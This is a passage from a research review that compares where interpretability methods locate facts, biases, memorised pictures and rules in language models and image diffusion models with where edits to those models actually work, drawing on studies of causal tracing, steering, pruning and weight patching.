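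Another weakness of the test is that each layer's steering direction comes from its own probe, and an inaccurate probe probably gives a poor direction. Steering might then fail at a low-ranked layer because the direction is wrong, even if the layer strongly influences who appears in the picture. The comparison shows that accurate probes give useful directions, but it doesn't fully separate the choice of layer from the choice of direction.

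Fine-tuning avoids this problem because training determines the changes. Zaleska and colleagues compared fine-tuning selected cross-attention layers with fine-tuning random ones. They selected the layers by giving one layer at a time a more specific prompt, such as "image of a woman", and seeing how much the result changed.

| Layers fine-tuned | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
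| Located by changing the prompt | 0.515 | 0.699 | 0.485 |
| Random | 0.542 | 0.733 | 0.537 |

Editing the located layers gave a lower discrepancy than editing random layers each time, but the differences were small. Editing random layers gave 45% of the located layers' improvement for gender, 36% for age and 29% for race. Even the located layers reduced the original discrepancy by only 7% to 13%. The result supports localisation, but less strongly than the steering test does.

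Zaleska and colleagues argue that a model uses one mechanism to choose an attribute the prompt leaves unspecified and another to follow an explicit request. They trained probes to tell whether the prompt had requested the gender of the person pictured. The probes were right 62% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 50% for guessing. But the word "man" in a prompt could leave traces in the activations even if the same mechanism produced both requested and unrequested men.

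Steering directions learned from explicit prompts also reduced gender bias about as well as directions learned from open prompts, with discrepancies of 0.087 and 0.089, but the directions from explicit prompts changed the pictures more. The similar reductions in bias suggest that the two cases have much in common, at least at the layers tested.

The method also worked on FLUX. Steering ten selected layers raised the share of women from 61% to 98%, and steering the other way raised the share of men from 39% to 95%. The researchers did not compare these layers with ten others. They also changed a dog's pose in SD-XL, which involves the arrangement of a picture more directly, but they show only sample images.

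### Steering and weight changes can favour different layers

*TADA* (2026) found a similar split between types of edit in audio diffusion models. Activation steering worked better when limited to the located layers, while weight-based sliders (changes to the weights whose strength a user can adjust) worked worse when limited to them.

One possible reason is that steering pushes every chosen layer, even where that doesn't help, so leaving out unhelpful layers reduces the damage. Training can instead learn small changes that work together across many layers, and restricting it to a few layers prevents this. But restricting training doesn't always make it worse, since localised fine-tuning of PixArt-α did better than training the whole model.

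The table lists the main comparisons in image diffusion models, including *FairFlow*'s earlier test of steering against stereotypes.

| Study and edit | Other layers tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues, DiffQuickFix | The encoder's 11 other self-attention layers | Only the located layer worked |
| Basu and colleagues, LocoEdit | All cross-attention layers at once, in example pictures only | Located layers did better on some objects and facts |
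| Basu and colleagues, LocoEdit on DeepFloyd | None | The edit failed at the located layers |
| *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, learning a new subject | All 28 blocks together | Nine located blocks did better |
| *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, forgetting a style | All 28 blocks together | Five located blocks removed styles about as well, with less damage |
| Zaleska and colleagues, steering towards Obama | 20 random layers; all 70 | Located layers beat random ones; all 70 had more effect but did more damage |
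| Zaleska and colleagues, fine-tuning against bias | Random layers | Located layers did slightly better |
| *FairFlow*, steering against stereotypes | Random and "bottom" layers | Located layers did best, but random ones also helped |

None of these edits was designed to change a structural rule. The edits to gender come closest, since Zaleska and colleagues suggest that self-attention makes separate cues, such as hairstyle and lipstick, agree. But steering changes which gender the cues indicate and doesn't change the rule that they should agree. The edit that reversed reflections in a GAN did change a structural rule, but Bau and colleagues had chosen that layer by editing, so the result doesn't test whether locating a rule predicts the effect of editing it.

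## What did direct tests in language models find?

Researchers have scored every layer of a language model for one item at a time, edited the same layers for the same item, and checked whether the scores agree with the results of the edits. Hardly any study of image generators has done this. The language-model tests used facts rather than structural rules, but their methods are closely related to those in the image work. Basu and colleagues adapted causal tracing from the language-model research, and ROME, the usual edit in these tests, adapts the rank-one edit for GANs to text. David Bau helped develop both edits.

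### A tracing effect and an edit score for every fact

A language model is a stack of similar layers, each with an attention part and a feedforward part. Kevin Meng and colleagues traced many facts and found that, on average, restoring the feedforward parts of early to middle layers did the most to bring back the correct answer. They therefore designed ROME, introduced in 2022, to change the output matrix of one such part. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

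Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the trace of a particular fact predicts how well an edit to that fact works. They used 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, such as the Autonomous University of Madrid being in Spain. The tracing effect of a layer is

(p restored − p noisy) / (p clean − p noisy),

where p is the probability of the right answer in each of the three runs. In one of their examples, GPT-J names Seattle as the city of the Space Needle with a probability of 0.923, which noise on the name reduces to 0.001. Restoring a layer that raised it to 0.462 would give an effect of 0.5. In practice they restored five neighbouring layers together and kept the largest effect over all the tokens in the prompt.

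ROME then had to make the model give a false answer, such as Sweden. The edit score is the gain in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible gain:

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before).

Hase and colleagues repeated the edit at nine layers from the first to the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and how easily the fact could be changed there was −0.13, and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. If tracing were a good guide to where to edit, facts with a larger effect at a layer would have been easier to change there.

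The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points to what the layer already explained.

The choice of layer mattered less than the figure of 94.7% suggests. ROME's average score was above 0.96 at every tested layer except layer 28, the last, so an edit at any of the others usually replaced the fact. The errors reported for the regressions imply that the score was close to zero at layer 28, so nearly all of the 94.7% comes from the difference between that layer and the others.

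This also left little variation for tracing to predict, because most edits outside layer 28 were almost perfect. Other measures varied more. When Hase and colleagues reworded the prompts, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in the score, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. They also measured collateral change, which is an edit's effect on similar subjects, such as Marseille after an edit to Paris. Layer and tracing together explained just 1.5% of the variance in it. So tracing predicted little on these measures too, and the layer also predicted little of the collateral change.

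### Edits that resemble the tracing more closely

The results might have disagreed because replacing a fact is a different task from restoring one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, each with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT (a related method that spreads its change over several layers), and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The table's middle column gives the share of variance in edit scores that the layer alone explains, as a range across the four methods. The last column gives the largest additional share that tracing explained with any method.

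| What the edit should do | Explained by the layer alone | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the right answer with a false one | 68–95% | 0.2 points |
| Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 7–75% | 1.5 points |
| Make the right answer less likely | 64–93% | 0.3 points |
| Make the right answer more likely | 38–91% | 1.1 points |
| Produce the right answer although the subject is noisy | 35–70% | 3.2 points |

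The last task, Fact Forcing, has little practical use, but it shares tracing's noisy input and goal. Tracing improved predictions most on this task, adding 2.7 points when the researchers fine-tuned one layer and 3.2 when they fine-tuned five. It added only 0.3 points with ROME, so tracing had little predictive value even on a task designed to match it.

A fact might also be spread over so many layers that any edit affects part of it, so Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing still improved the prediction of ROME's success by only 0.2 points. The conclusion also held when they replaced tracing with ablation, and when they tried another set of facts and another model, GPT-2 XL.

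### Averages can agree when single facts do not

Before this study, Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing only as averages over many facts. Those averages can agree perfectly even when tracing a particular fact is no help in deciding how to edit it. The following invented example has four facts and three layers.

| Fact | Early: tracing | Early: edit | Middle: tracing | Middle: edit | Late: tracing | Late: edit |
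|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both averages fall steadily from the early layer to the late one, so their correlation across the three layers is 1. But at the early layer, facts A and B have the same tracing effect and different edit scores, as do C and D. The correlation over the four facts is 0 at each of the three layers.

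Over all 12 pairs of numbers, the layer alone explains 73% of the variance in edit scores, and tracing alone explains 26%. Together they explain 73%, because tracing predicts the edit score only by indicating which layer a pair came from. Editing each fact where its own trace peaks would mean using the early layer for A and B and the middle layer for C and D, with an average score of 0.7. Always using the early layer would give an average of 0.8.

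In real models, too, editing at one fixed layer usually works nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact at every layer of three language models, using a variant of ROME. They compared each fact's best layer with the single layer that was best on average. In most cases, accuracy at the fixed layer was less than 0.025 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The clearest exceptions came from WikiBio, a set of biographical texts.

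| Model, on WikiBio | Each fact's own best layer | Best fixed layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.682 |

In this test, some facts had a better layer of their own than the fixed layer. However, the first column reports the best result after trying every layer, so it is an upper bound rather than the result of a method for choosing a layer. Tracing also did much worse than the fixed layer.

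Datta and colleagues found that editing layers chosen from the average trace generally worked better than editing random ones. Choosing layers with a score that takes the intended edit into account worked slightly better than tracing. For each layer, the score compares the change in weights that would strengthen the old answer with the change that would strengthen the new one. The layer where these changes are most similar in direction is chosen. On GPT-2 XL, this improved the overall editing score by an average of 1.9% over tracing. The best layers were similar for different sets of facts within a model, but their position varied between models.

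Individual traces may predict so little because they aren't stable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such edits, tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. Averaging over many prompts would smooth out such shifts. Hase and colleagues traced and edited each fact with the same prompt, so changes in wording can't fully explain their result. But someone who wants an edit to hold under every wording has no single trace to guide the choice of layer.

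Many researchers still choose which layers to edit by tracing, usually using averages over many inputs. *Moir* (2026), for instance, traces 100 prompts per model and edits the six neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. Choosing layers separately for each input can help a little. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tried this on Gemma3, a model that handles both pictures and text, using a separate network to compute the edits. Edits succeeded 94.8% of the time at the last three layers, 95.2% at layers chosen by tracing and 96.0% at layers chosen for each input. But on one measure of how well the edits generalised, choosing layers for each input did worst, at 91.1% against 93.3% for tracing.

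### The best possible edit at a random place

Hase and colleagues used standard edits, which may suit some layers better than others. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best edit at each location. They studied the general tendency to answer truthfully in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads each. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions.

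Wang and Veitch started with an existing method that trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. The method steers each selected head by adding the difference between its average activations for true and false answers, scaled by an adjustable strength. They compared this with steering 16 randomly chosen heads, using 16 such random sets. Steering the selected heads scored far better on a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness, and steering many of the random sets had no noticeable effect.

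This evidence for the location is weaker than it looks. As in Zaleska and colleagues' steering test, a head with a poor probe also gets a poor steering direction.

Wang and Veitch removed this handicap by training the edit. Their training made true answers more likely relative to false ones, and they allowed it to change a layer's output r only as follows:

r′ = r + (a · o) Σₕ Wₕbₕ.

Here o contains the outputs of all heads in the layer, and Wₕ is the matrix that converts the output of head h. The learned vector bₕ gives the direction of the change at head h and is zero for every head outside the chosen set. The learned vector a sets the strength of the change for each input.

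Editing the 16 located heads this way worked about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of them matched the full training. None of the five had an accurate probe. The located heads did slightly better only on multiple-choice questions, where the model rates given answers instead of writing its own.

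A successful edit at the location identified for a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is held there. The edit may simply have been flexible enough to work at that location.

There are two reasons not to generalize this result. First, the formula limits which heads can write the change, but a · o can draw on every head in the layer, so an edit to "one head" still uses information from the other 31. Second, truthfulness is a broad tendency that many parts of a network can presumably shift in the same direction. Making reflections dark under bright windows without changing the rest of the picture is a narrower task, and it may be harder to do by editing an arbitrary location.

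### Erasing information from a known place

The evidence so far concerns changing what a model says, but location may matter more when the aim is to remove information from the weights. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LACUNA* by putting information in a known location. They trained language models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and made some of the weights available for storing their details. Training on each group's details could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of those available weights, while training on ordinary text could change all the model's weights.

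Boglioni and colleagues then applied leading methods for making a model forget. These methods suppressed the answers well, but they targeted weights very imprecisely, and later attacks could recover the details. When the researchers applied a simple method to the right weights, it erased the details thoroughly, and they mostly stayed erased under attack.

This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, whose erasure task measured only how likely the model was to give the answer. A model can stop giving an answer and still contain the information. Basu and colleagues saw something similar in Stable Diffusion. After an edit redirected the Eiffel Tower's name, the tower still appeared in Parisian scenery.

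The artificial training seriously limits this result, though. Boglioni and colleagues forced each group's details into a separate set of weights, and ordinary training may not separate facts this way. Each set also consists of scattered individual weights, which ranking whole layers would not find. The result shows that knowing the correct location helps when information is confined to one place, but not that tracing can find that place.

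### Language models that work by denoising

Masked diffusion language models are closer to image generators in how they generate output. They start with a row of masked tokens and fill it in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right, and any token can use information from those on both sides of it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared tracing with editing in two such models, LLaDA and Dream.

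Researchers traced the feedforward modules at the subject's last token, then used MEMIT to edit each group of four neighbouring layers. The correlation between layer rankings by tracing effect and by edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early to middle layers, while edits kept working over a much wider range of layers.

The 0.98 correlation is between averages, like the bottom row of the invented table, so it doesn't contradict the near-zero correlations in GPT-J. Park and Jo traced one set of facts and edited another, so they couldn't have compared the results fact by fact. Neighbouring groups also share three of their four layers, so the curves are bound to be fairly smooth, and the correlation rests on fewer independent comparisons than there are groups.

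Localisation methods can agree with each other and still predict edit success poorly. Park and Jo also located facts by ablation and by a gradient-based score. In Dream, both had a correlation of 0.98 with tracing, but tracing had a correlation of only 0.33 with edit success. The methods probably correctly identified the layers that matter for recall, but editing also worked in many other layers.

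An edit in a suitable place could also fail because of how these models generate text. Park and Jo calculated each edit with the whole answer masked. This worked for one-token answers, but the models generate longer answers in stages, with some tokens visible while others are still masked. The table shows how often the edited model gave the complete new answer. LLaMA and Qwen are comparable models that write from left to right.

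| Tokens in the new answer | LLaDA | LLaMA | Dream | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 95% | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 47% | 97% |
| 4 | 27% | 89% | 34% | 95% |

Park and Jo then took cases in which LLaDA predicted every token of the new answer correctly when all of them were masked. In 33% to 53% of these cases, revealing one correct token made at least one of the remaining predictions wrong. When they also used partly revealed answers to calculate the edit, success on four-token answers rose to 73% in LLaDA and 80% in Dream. They edited the same layers as before, so the earlier poor results came from how the edit was calculated rather than from its location.

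### What carries over to image generators

The warning about averages applies to most of the image work. Basu and colleagues' maps of Stable Diffusion average over many captions, and *FairFlow* chose layers from scores averaged over gender and race. Such a map might identify good layers for styles in general without showing that one style needs a different layer. DeepFloyd would be a good model for testing this, because LocoGen found different layers there for Monet and Van Gogh. Comparing individual rules would require many structural rules, and Bau and colleagues' reversed reflections are only one.

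The finding that an edit works at almost any layer may not carry over to image generators. DiffQuickFix worked at only one of the 12 self-attention layers in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. This may be partly because DiffQuickFix copies a value that the layer already produces, whereas ROME can adapt to the layer by searching for whatever new value makes the model give the desired answer. A search like ROME's might succeed at more layers of the encoder, which would make the located layer less distinctive.

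The layers of an image generator can also differ more than those of a language model. GPT-J's layers all have the same form and work on the same row of tokens. In a GAN or a U-Net, the grid size varies between layers, so a layer that can move a wall may be unable to adjust a texture. The choice of layer, and even a rough location from averages, could therefore matter more in these models. Diffusion transformers are more like language models because they have long stacks of similar blocks, and *FairFlow* did get a large part of its improvement in Stable Diffusion 3 with random layers.

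Park and Jo's results for longer answers are probably relevant to any generator that works in steps. In an image model, an edit calculated from activations at one step might make a shadow fall the right way at first, but the same layers might redraw it wrongly at a later step. A researcher who saw the edit fail could easily conclude, mistakenly, that it had been made in the wrong location.

Facts are also easier to trace than structural rules, because the prompt names their subject. The nearest equivalent in language models is *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), which traced general rules as formulas, as descriptions in words, and as particular instances. In GPT-J, the formulas and descriptions had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, while the instances peaked in layers 13 to 15. The paper therefore proposes separate edits to different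 groups of layers. These results are again averages over many prompts, but they suggest that a rule can have more than one location even when tracing works well. An image generator might similarly use some layers for a rule's general form, such as which side of a pole the shadow falls on, and others for the exact length of the shadow in one picture.

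## Why can a located layer be the wrong place to edit?

Hase and colleagues' result has two possible explanations. Tracing may have identified the wrong layers of GPT-J, or it may have correctly identified where the model recalls a fact without helping researchers change that fact. Memorised training pictures are a good case for distinguishing these explanations, because researchers know exactly what the model should stop producing and can check whether it comes back.

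### Single neurons for whole pictures

Some captions make Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduce a training picture almost pixel for pixel, whatever noise it starts from. This copying links one caption to one complete picture, so it is not a structural rule. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched for the neurons responsible in the value layers of cross-attention, where a neuron is one of the numbers the layer computes from each word's vector. They left out the enlarging half of the U-Net because blocking value layers there hardly affected the copying.

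Their method, NeMo, first compares a neuron's activation a for the memorised caption with its usual behaviour:

z = (a − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over ordinary captions. It switches off neurons whose z is above 5 or below −5, then relaxes this limit in steps of 0.25 until the copying stops, adding the most active neurons of each layer as it goes. To detect copying cheaply, it runs only the first denoising step from several noise samples, since a memorised caption makes the model change all of them in much the same way. NeMo then switches the neurons back on, first by layer and then singly, and discards any whose return doesn't restart the copying.

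For captions that produced near-exact copies, a median of four neurons were left, and for 28 captions only one was left. Hintersdorf and colleagues measured copying with SSCD, an automatic score of how similar two pictures are. Switching off the located neurons lowered the similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off as many random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. The pictures still matched their captions about as well as before. Few localisation studies of image generators include a control as direct as this comparison with random neurons.

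It's less clear what the neurons contain. Two neurons in the first of these layers account for 17% of the near-exact copies. One has to do with depicting people and the other with podcast covers, so neither belongs to a single picture. A neuron in these layers has only 768 weights, far fewer than the 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion's compressed version of a picture. Hintersdorf and colleagues write that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net, such as the convolutional layers, carry it out.

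### Other routes to the same picture

In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pictures were really gone. They pruned the model with NeMo and, separately, with Wanda, a method from language-model research that here removes 1% of the weights in certain feedforward layers. They then searched for other text vectors that would make the pruned model produce the picture. The search changes only the input, not the weights, and the vectors it finds need not correspond to any words.

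The table gives the share of pictures for which at least one of ten attempts exceeded an SSCD score of 0.7.

| Model and pictures | With the original caption | With vectors found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised pictures, after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorised pictures, after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Pictures the unpruned model had not memorised | 0% | 2% |

Without pruning, the original captions reproduced 98% of the memorised pictures.

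The argument depends on the last row. The text vectors contain 59,136 numbers, over three times as many as the compressed picture, so a long enough search could in principle force the model to draw almost anything. Kowalczuk and colleagues confirmed this with 1,000-step searches on 100 ordinary photographs, all of which succeeded. But these photographs needed about 500 steps, whereas memorised pictures needed only about ten, so the researchers set a limit of 50 steps. After NeMo was applied, a single step brought back 73% of the memorised pictures. The small number of steps indicates that the model still held them, since success alone would not show this.

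They also ran 100 searches for one memorised picture from random starting points. All of them succeeded, and the resulting text vectors were even further apart than the starting points. At the first denoising step, with the same noise, these vectors produced activations that differed about as much as those for 100 captions of different memorised pictures. The sets of weights that NeMo and Wanda located also overlapped no more across vectors for the one picture than across captions for different pictures. In the layer where NeMo locates most of its neurons, the overlap for the one picture was about 0.6.

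So pruning the neurons that NeMo finds for a caption closes only one route to the picture. Repeating NeMo on newly found vectors didn't solve the problem. Wanda could remove the pictures by pruning 10% of the weights instead of 1%, but picture quality suffered. FID rose from 16.86 to 37.34, compared with 14.44 for the unpruned model.

Kowalczuk and colleagues instead fine-tune the whole U-Net. They use the pruned model to generate pictures that resemble the memorised ones without copying them. They then repeatedly search for vectors that still trigger a copy and train the model to generate the harmless pictures from those vectors. They also train it on ordinary captioned pictures to maintain general quality. After five passes through the data, the search recovered only 2% of the memorised pictures, and FID had improved slightly to 13.61. In Stable Diffusion v2.0, the search recovered 6%,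 compared with 100% after NeMo.

### Is the memory spread out, or only its triggers?

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not local, but their evidence better supports the narrower claim that its triggers are not local. In a value layer, activations are a linear function of the text vectors, so vectors that are far apart will nearly always produce different activations, whatever picture results. The researchers saw similar differences throughout the U-Net, but they measured them at the first denoising step, before the picture has taken shape, so the paths from different triggers might still converge on the same weights later. They accept that layers they didn't study could show signs of locality, although Hintersdorf and colleagues had found that switching off convolutional neurons did not stop the copying.

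The success of full fine-tuning doesn't settle the question, because it changes all the weights, while pruning changes only a few, and it trains against many triggers instead of one caption. Fine-tuning only the located layers against the same triggers would show which difference mattered. Kowalczuk and colleagues tried low-rank adaptation, which failed, but it limits the kind of change as well as the number of weights. Targeting a small set of weights worked in Boglioni and colleagues' language models, where the right weights were known in advance.

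Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, make the case for a location. For each cross-attention head in Stable Diffusion v1.4, they compare the attention map A with the caption and the map A₀ without it:

S = 1 − (A · A₀) / (‖A‖ ‖A₀‖).

For memorised captions, a few heads in the first four layers have unusually high scores. Switching off the three highest-scoring heads in each of these layers reduced copying substantially, while switching off the three lowest had almost no effect. Switching off three random heads per layer reduced copying moderately. Each layer has eight heads, so a random three would include about one of the top three on average.

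Lian and colleagues then used a milder intervention. They computed the difference between a head's outputs with and without the caption, and removed the part of the head's output that lies along that difference. They did this for three heads per layer in different groups of layers.

| Cross-attention layers changed, out of 0 to 15 | Copying (SSCD) | Match with the caption (CLIP score) |
|---|---|---|
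| None | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 0–3 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 4–7 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 8–11 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 12–15 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4–15 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Changing the first four layers reduced copying more than changing all twelve others, and it preserved much more of the caption's content. This is good evidence that the location of the edit matters. But these experiments use the original captions, so their results match NeMo's for one route to copying and are consistent with the finding that other routes exist. Lian and colleagues choose the heads separately for each caption, so their method might also catch some of the other triggers, if those cause copying through similarly unusual attention.

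Structural rules could have several routes too. Small diffusion transformers with different text encoders used different heads to place objects, and a single model might also use more than one route for the same rule. Suppose an edit makes tables dark under bright windows when the prompt mentions a window. The shine might return when the model adds a window unprompted, or when the light comes through a glass door. An editor could check for this by testing the rule on inputs that produce the light in different ways, including some not used to locate the layer. A search for text vectors could go further, but it would need a comparison with pictures that should be hard for the model to produce, like the comparison with unmemorised photographs.

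### Activations that the network never produces

A location can also be misleading when only one route is involved, because the intervention that found it may have put the network into a state that never occurs naturally. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens, even when every value comes from a real run. Suppose a layer has two numbers, and its natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the edge of the disc. Combining the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

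Grant and colleagues tested three common ways of altering a language model's activations. Each time, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural samples differed from each other. Exchanging channels between two GAN pictures, as Besserve and colleagues did, also risks producing unnatural activations.

The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect anything later in the model. For example, if the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, adding v to the activations h doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. A difference that does affect later layers can also be harmless, for instance when it changes a number but not its sign, and only the sign matters. Whether a difference is harmless also depends on the claim being made. A change that cancels out over a whole layer can still mislead someone who wants to know what each weight contributes.

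Grant and colleagues give an example of the misleading kind. A small network classifies its input as A if the sum of three units is above zero, and as B otherwise. Each class comes in two varieties. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the two classes' average activations, a common way of steering a network.

| Input to the three units | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
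| A, first variety | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second variety | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either variety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first variety, after steering | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second variety, after steering | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The steering works for both varieties of B, but for the first it works through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. This success is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognises A. When Grant and colleagues moved the steered activations to the nearest point within the natural range of A, unit 3 became inactive again and the classification as A disappeared.

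In an extended version of the example, another number represents the context. When that number is low, the steered input is still classified as A. At 0.8, it is classified as a third class, C, although no natural input from either original class would be at that value. An editor who tested only low values would miss this side effect.

To catch such cases, a researcher can measure how far the altered activations lie from natural ones and look for units that become active only under the intervention. Moving the activations back into the natural range and repeating the test is more decisive, if that range can be estimated. Grant and colleagues also trained an intervention to produce activations close to averages of natural ones. In a synthetic task, interventions that stayed closer to the natural range also worked better on new classes. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance doesn't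 rule out hidden routes.

For GANs, this problem affects how to interpret the failure to make a door in the sky. In an edit, a new weight matrix may send later layers activations they have never received. Those activations could be poor evidence about the original network, but the edit is still usable if the pictures come out right in every setting that matters.

### Patches that open a dormant path

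Patching activations along a single direction, rather than replacing a whole unit or layer, can point to a location that is especially convincing but wrong. Distributed Alignment Search learns which directions to swap between two runs. Grant and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Makelov and colleagues showing that such a swap can affect behaviour by combining a direction that later layers ignore with a dormant one, whose value is the same for every input.

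In an invented example, a layer of an image generator that draws kitchens has two activations, n and d. The value of n is 1 if the kitchen has a window and −1 if it doesn't, but no later layer uses n. The value of d is 0 in every picture, but if it changed, a later layer would brighten the table by d. The experimenter takes a kitchen without a window, where the activations are (−1, 0), and replaces its value along some direction with the value from a kitchen with a window, where they are (1, 0).

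| Direction copied | Activations afterwards | Change in the table's brightness |
|---|---|---|
| n alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| d alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Halfway between n and d | (0, 1) | 1 |

The two kitchens differ along the diagonal because they differ in n. Copying that difference also changes d, which brightens the table. A search for the direction with the greatest effect would therefore choose the diagonal, wrongly suggesting that later layers get information about the window from this one in the unaltered network. Copying the n and d parts separately reveals the error.

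Probes are less prone to this error, because a probe trained to detect the window would learn to use n, and using d would not help. The risk is greater for methods that choose a direction by its effect on the output, including Bau and colleagues' search for the rank-one edit that reversed reflections in generated kitchens.

### Relays and sources

Even an intervention that uses only natural activations and normal paths can find a layer that just passes on what an earlier layer computed. For example, table brightness in one version of a generator might not depend on windows. Further training produces a second version with the usual rule by changing one weight in an early layer, so that the layer outputs s = w, where w is 1 if there is a window. In both versions, a middle layer outputs r = s, and a late layer sets the brightness to r. Copying the middle layer's activation from the second version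 into the first makes the table shine. Copying the middle layer's weights does nothing, because they are the same in both versions, so transferring the rule requires copying the early layer's weights.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, use this difference to separate sources from relays. They studied pairs of language models with the same architecture, a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. For each attention head or feedforward neuron c, they replace c's weights in the base model with the trained ones, keep the input fixed and calculate

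E(c) = (F(base with c replaced) − F(base)) / (F(trained) − F(base)),

averaged over inputs. F measures how closely the activations at a chosen layer match a direction that represents the instruction, which comes from comparing inputs with and without it. A score of 1 means that replacing c closed the whole gap between the models. For comparison, they also copied c's activation instead of its weights and calculated the same score.

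In Sun and colleagues' main example, the instruction is to write in English capitals. Copying activations pointed to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed to neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the middle heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons had larger effects in both tests. Tracing back from the 20 most important heads led to many of the same neurons, with an average overlap of 51% for this task and about 35% over six tasks. Sun and colleagues therefore interpret the heads as relays and the neurons as candidate sources.

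The order of the layers is convincing, but the contrast between heads and neurons is less so. The neuron swaps replaced every weight belonging to the neuron, while the head swaps replaced only the query and output weights, because several heads can share the same keys and values. The further training had also changed the feedforward weights more than the attention weights on average, so swapping feedforward weights had more change to transfer. The study also covered only six kinds of instruction for which a reliable direction could be found.

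Sun and colleagues also transplanted the top 5% of located weights into the base model. Selecting by weights recovered more of the instruction-following ability than selecting by activations in every comparison they report. This is a better result for localisation than most of the tests on facts, but the edit is nearly the same operation as the one used to score the weights. The result shows that many small transplants add up, which was not guaranteed, but not that these neurons would be a good place to teach the model a different instruction.

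Weight patching also needs two models that differ in the behaviour being studied. For a structural rule, a researcher could fine-tune a generator of kitchen images on pictures with the reflections removed, then copy the fine-tuned model's layers one at a time into the original. This would show which weights the fine-tuning used to suppress the rule. The original training might have stored the rule in other weights, so the test would identify a source only for this pair of models.

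Editing a relay can work. In the three-layer example, changing the middle layer to r = 1 − s inverts the rule just as well as changing the source. A relay is a bad place to edit if other paths also carry s to the table, or if the goal is to remove the information instead of redirecting it. Editing NeMo's neurons probably failed for both reasons.

### Later layers that compensate

A network can also partly cancel an intervention as the network runs. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They gave it the beginnings of factual statements and measured each layer's importance to the answer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's score. The total effect is how much the score changes when they replace that output with outputs from other prompts and let all later layers respond.

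For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues examine, ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more than before. Some feedforward layers that normally lower the answer's score also lowered it less. The model was trained without randomly switching off parts, so such training can't explain the compensation.

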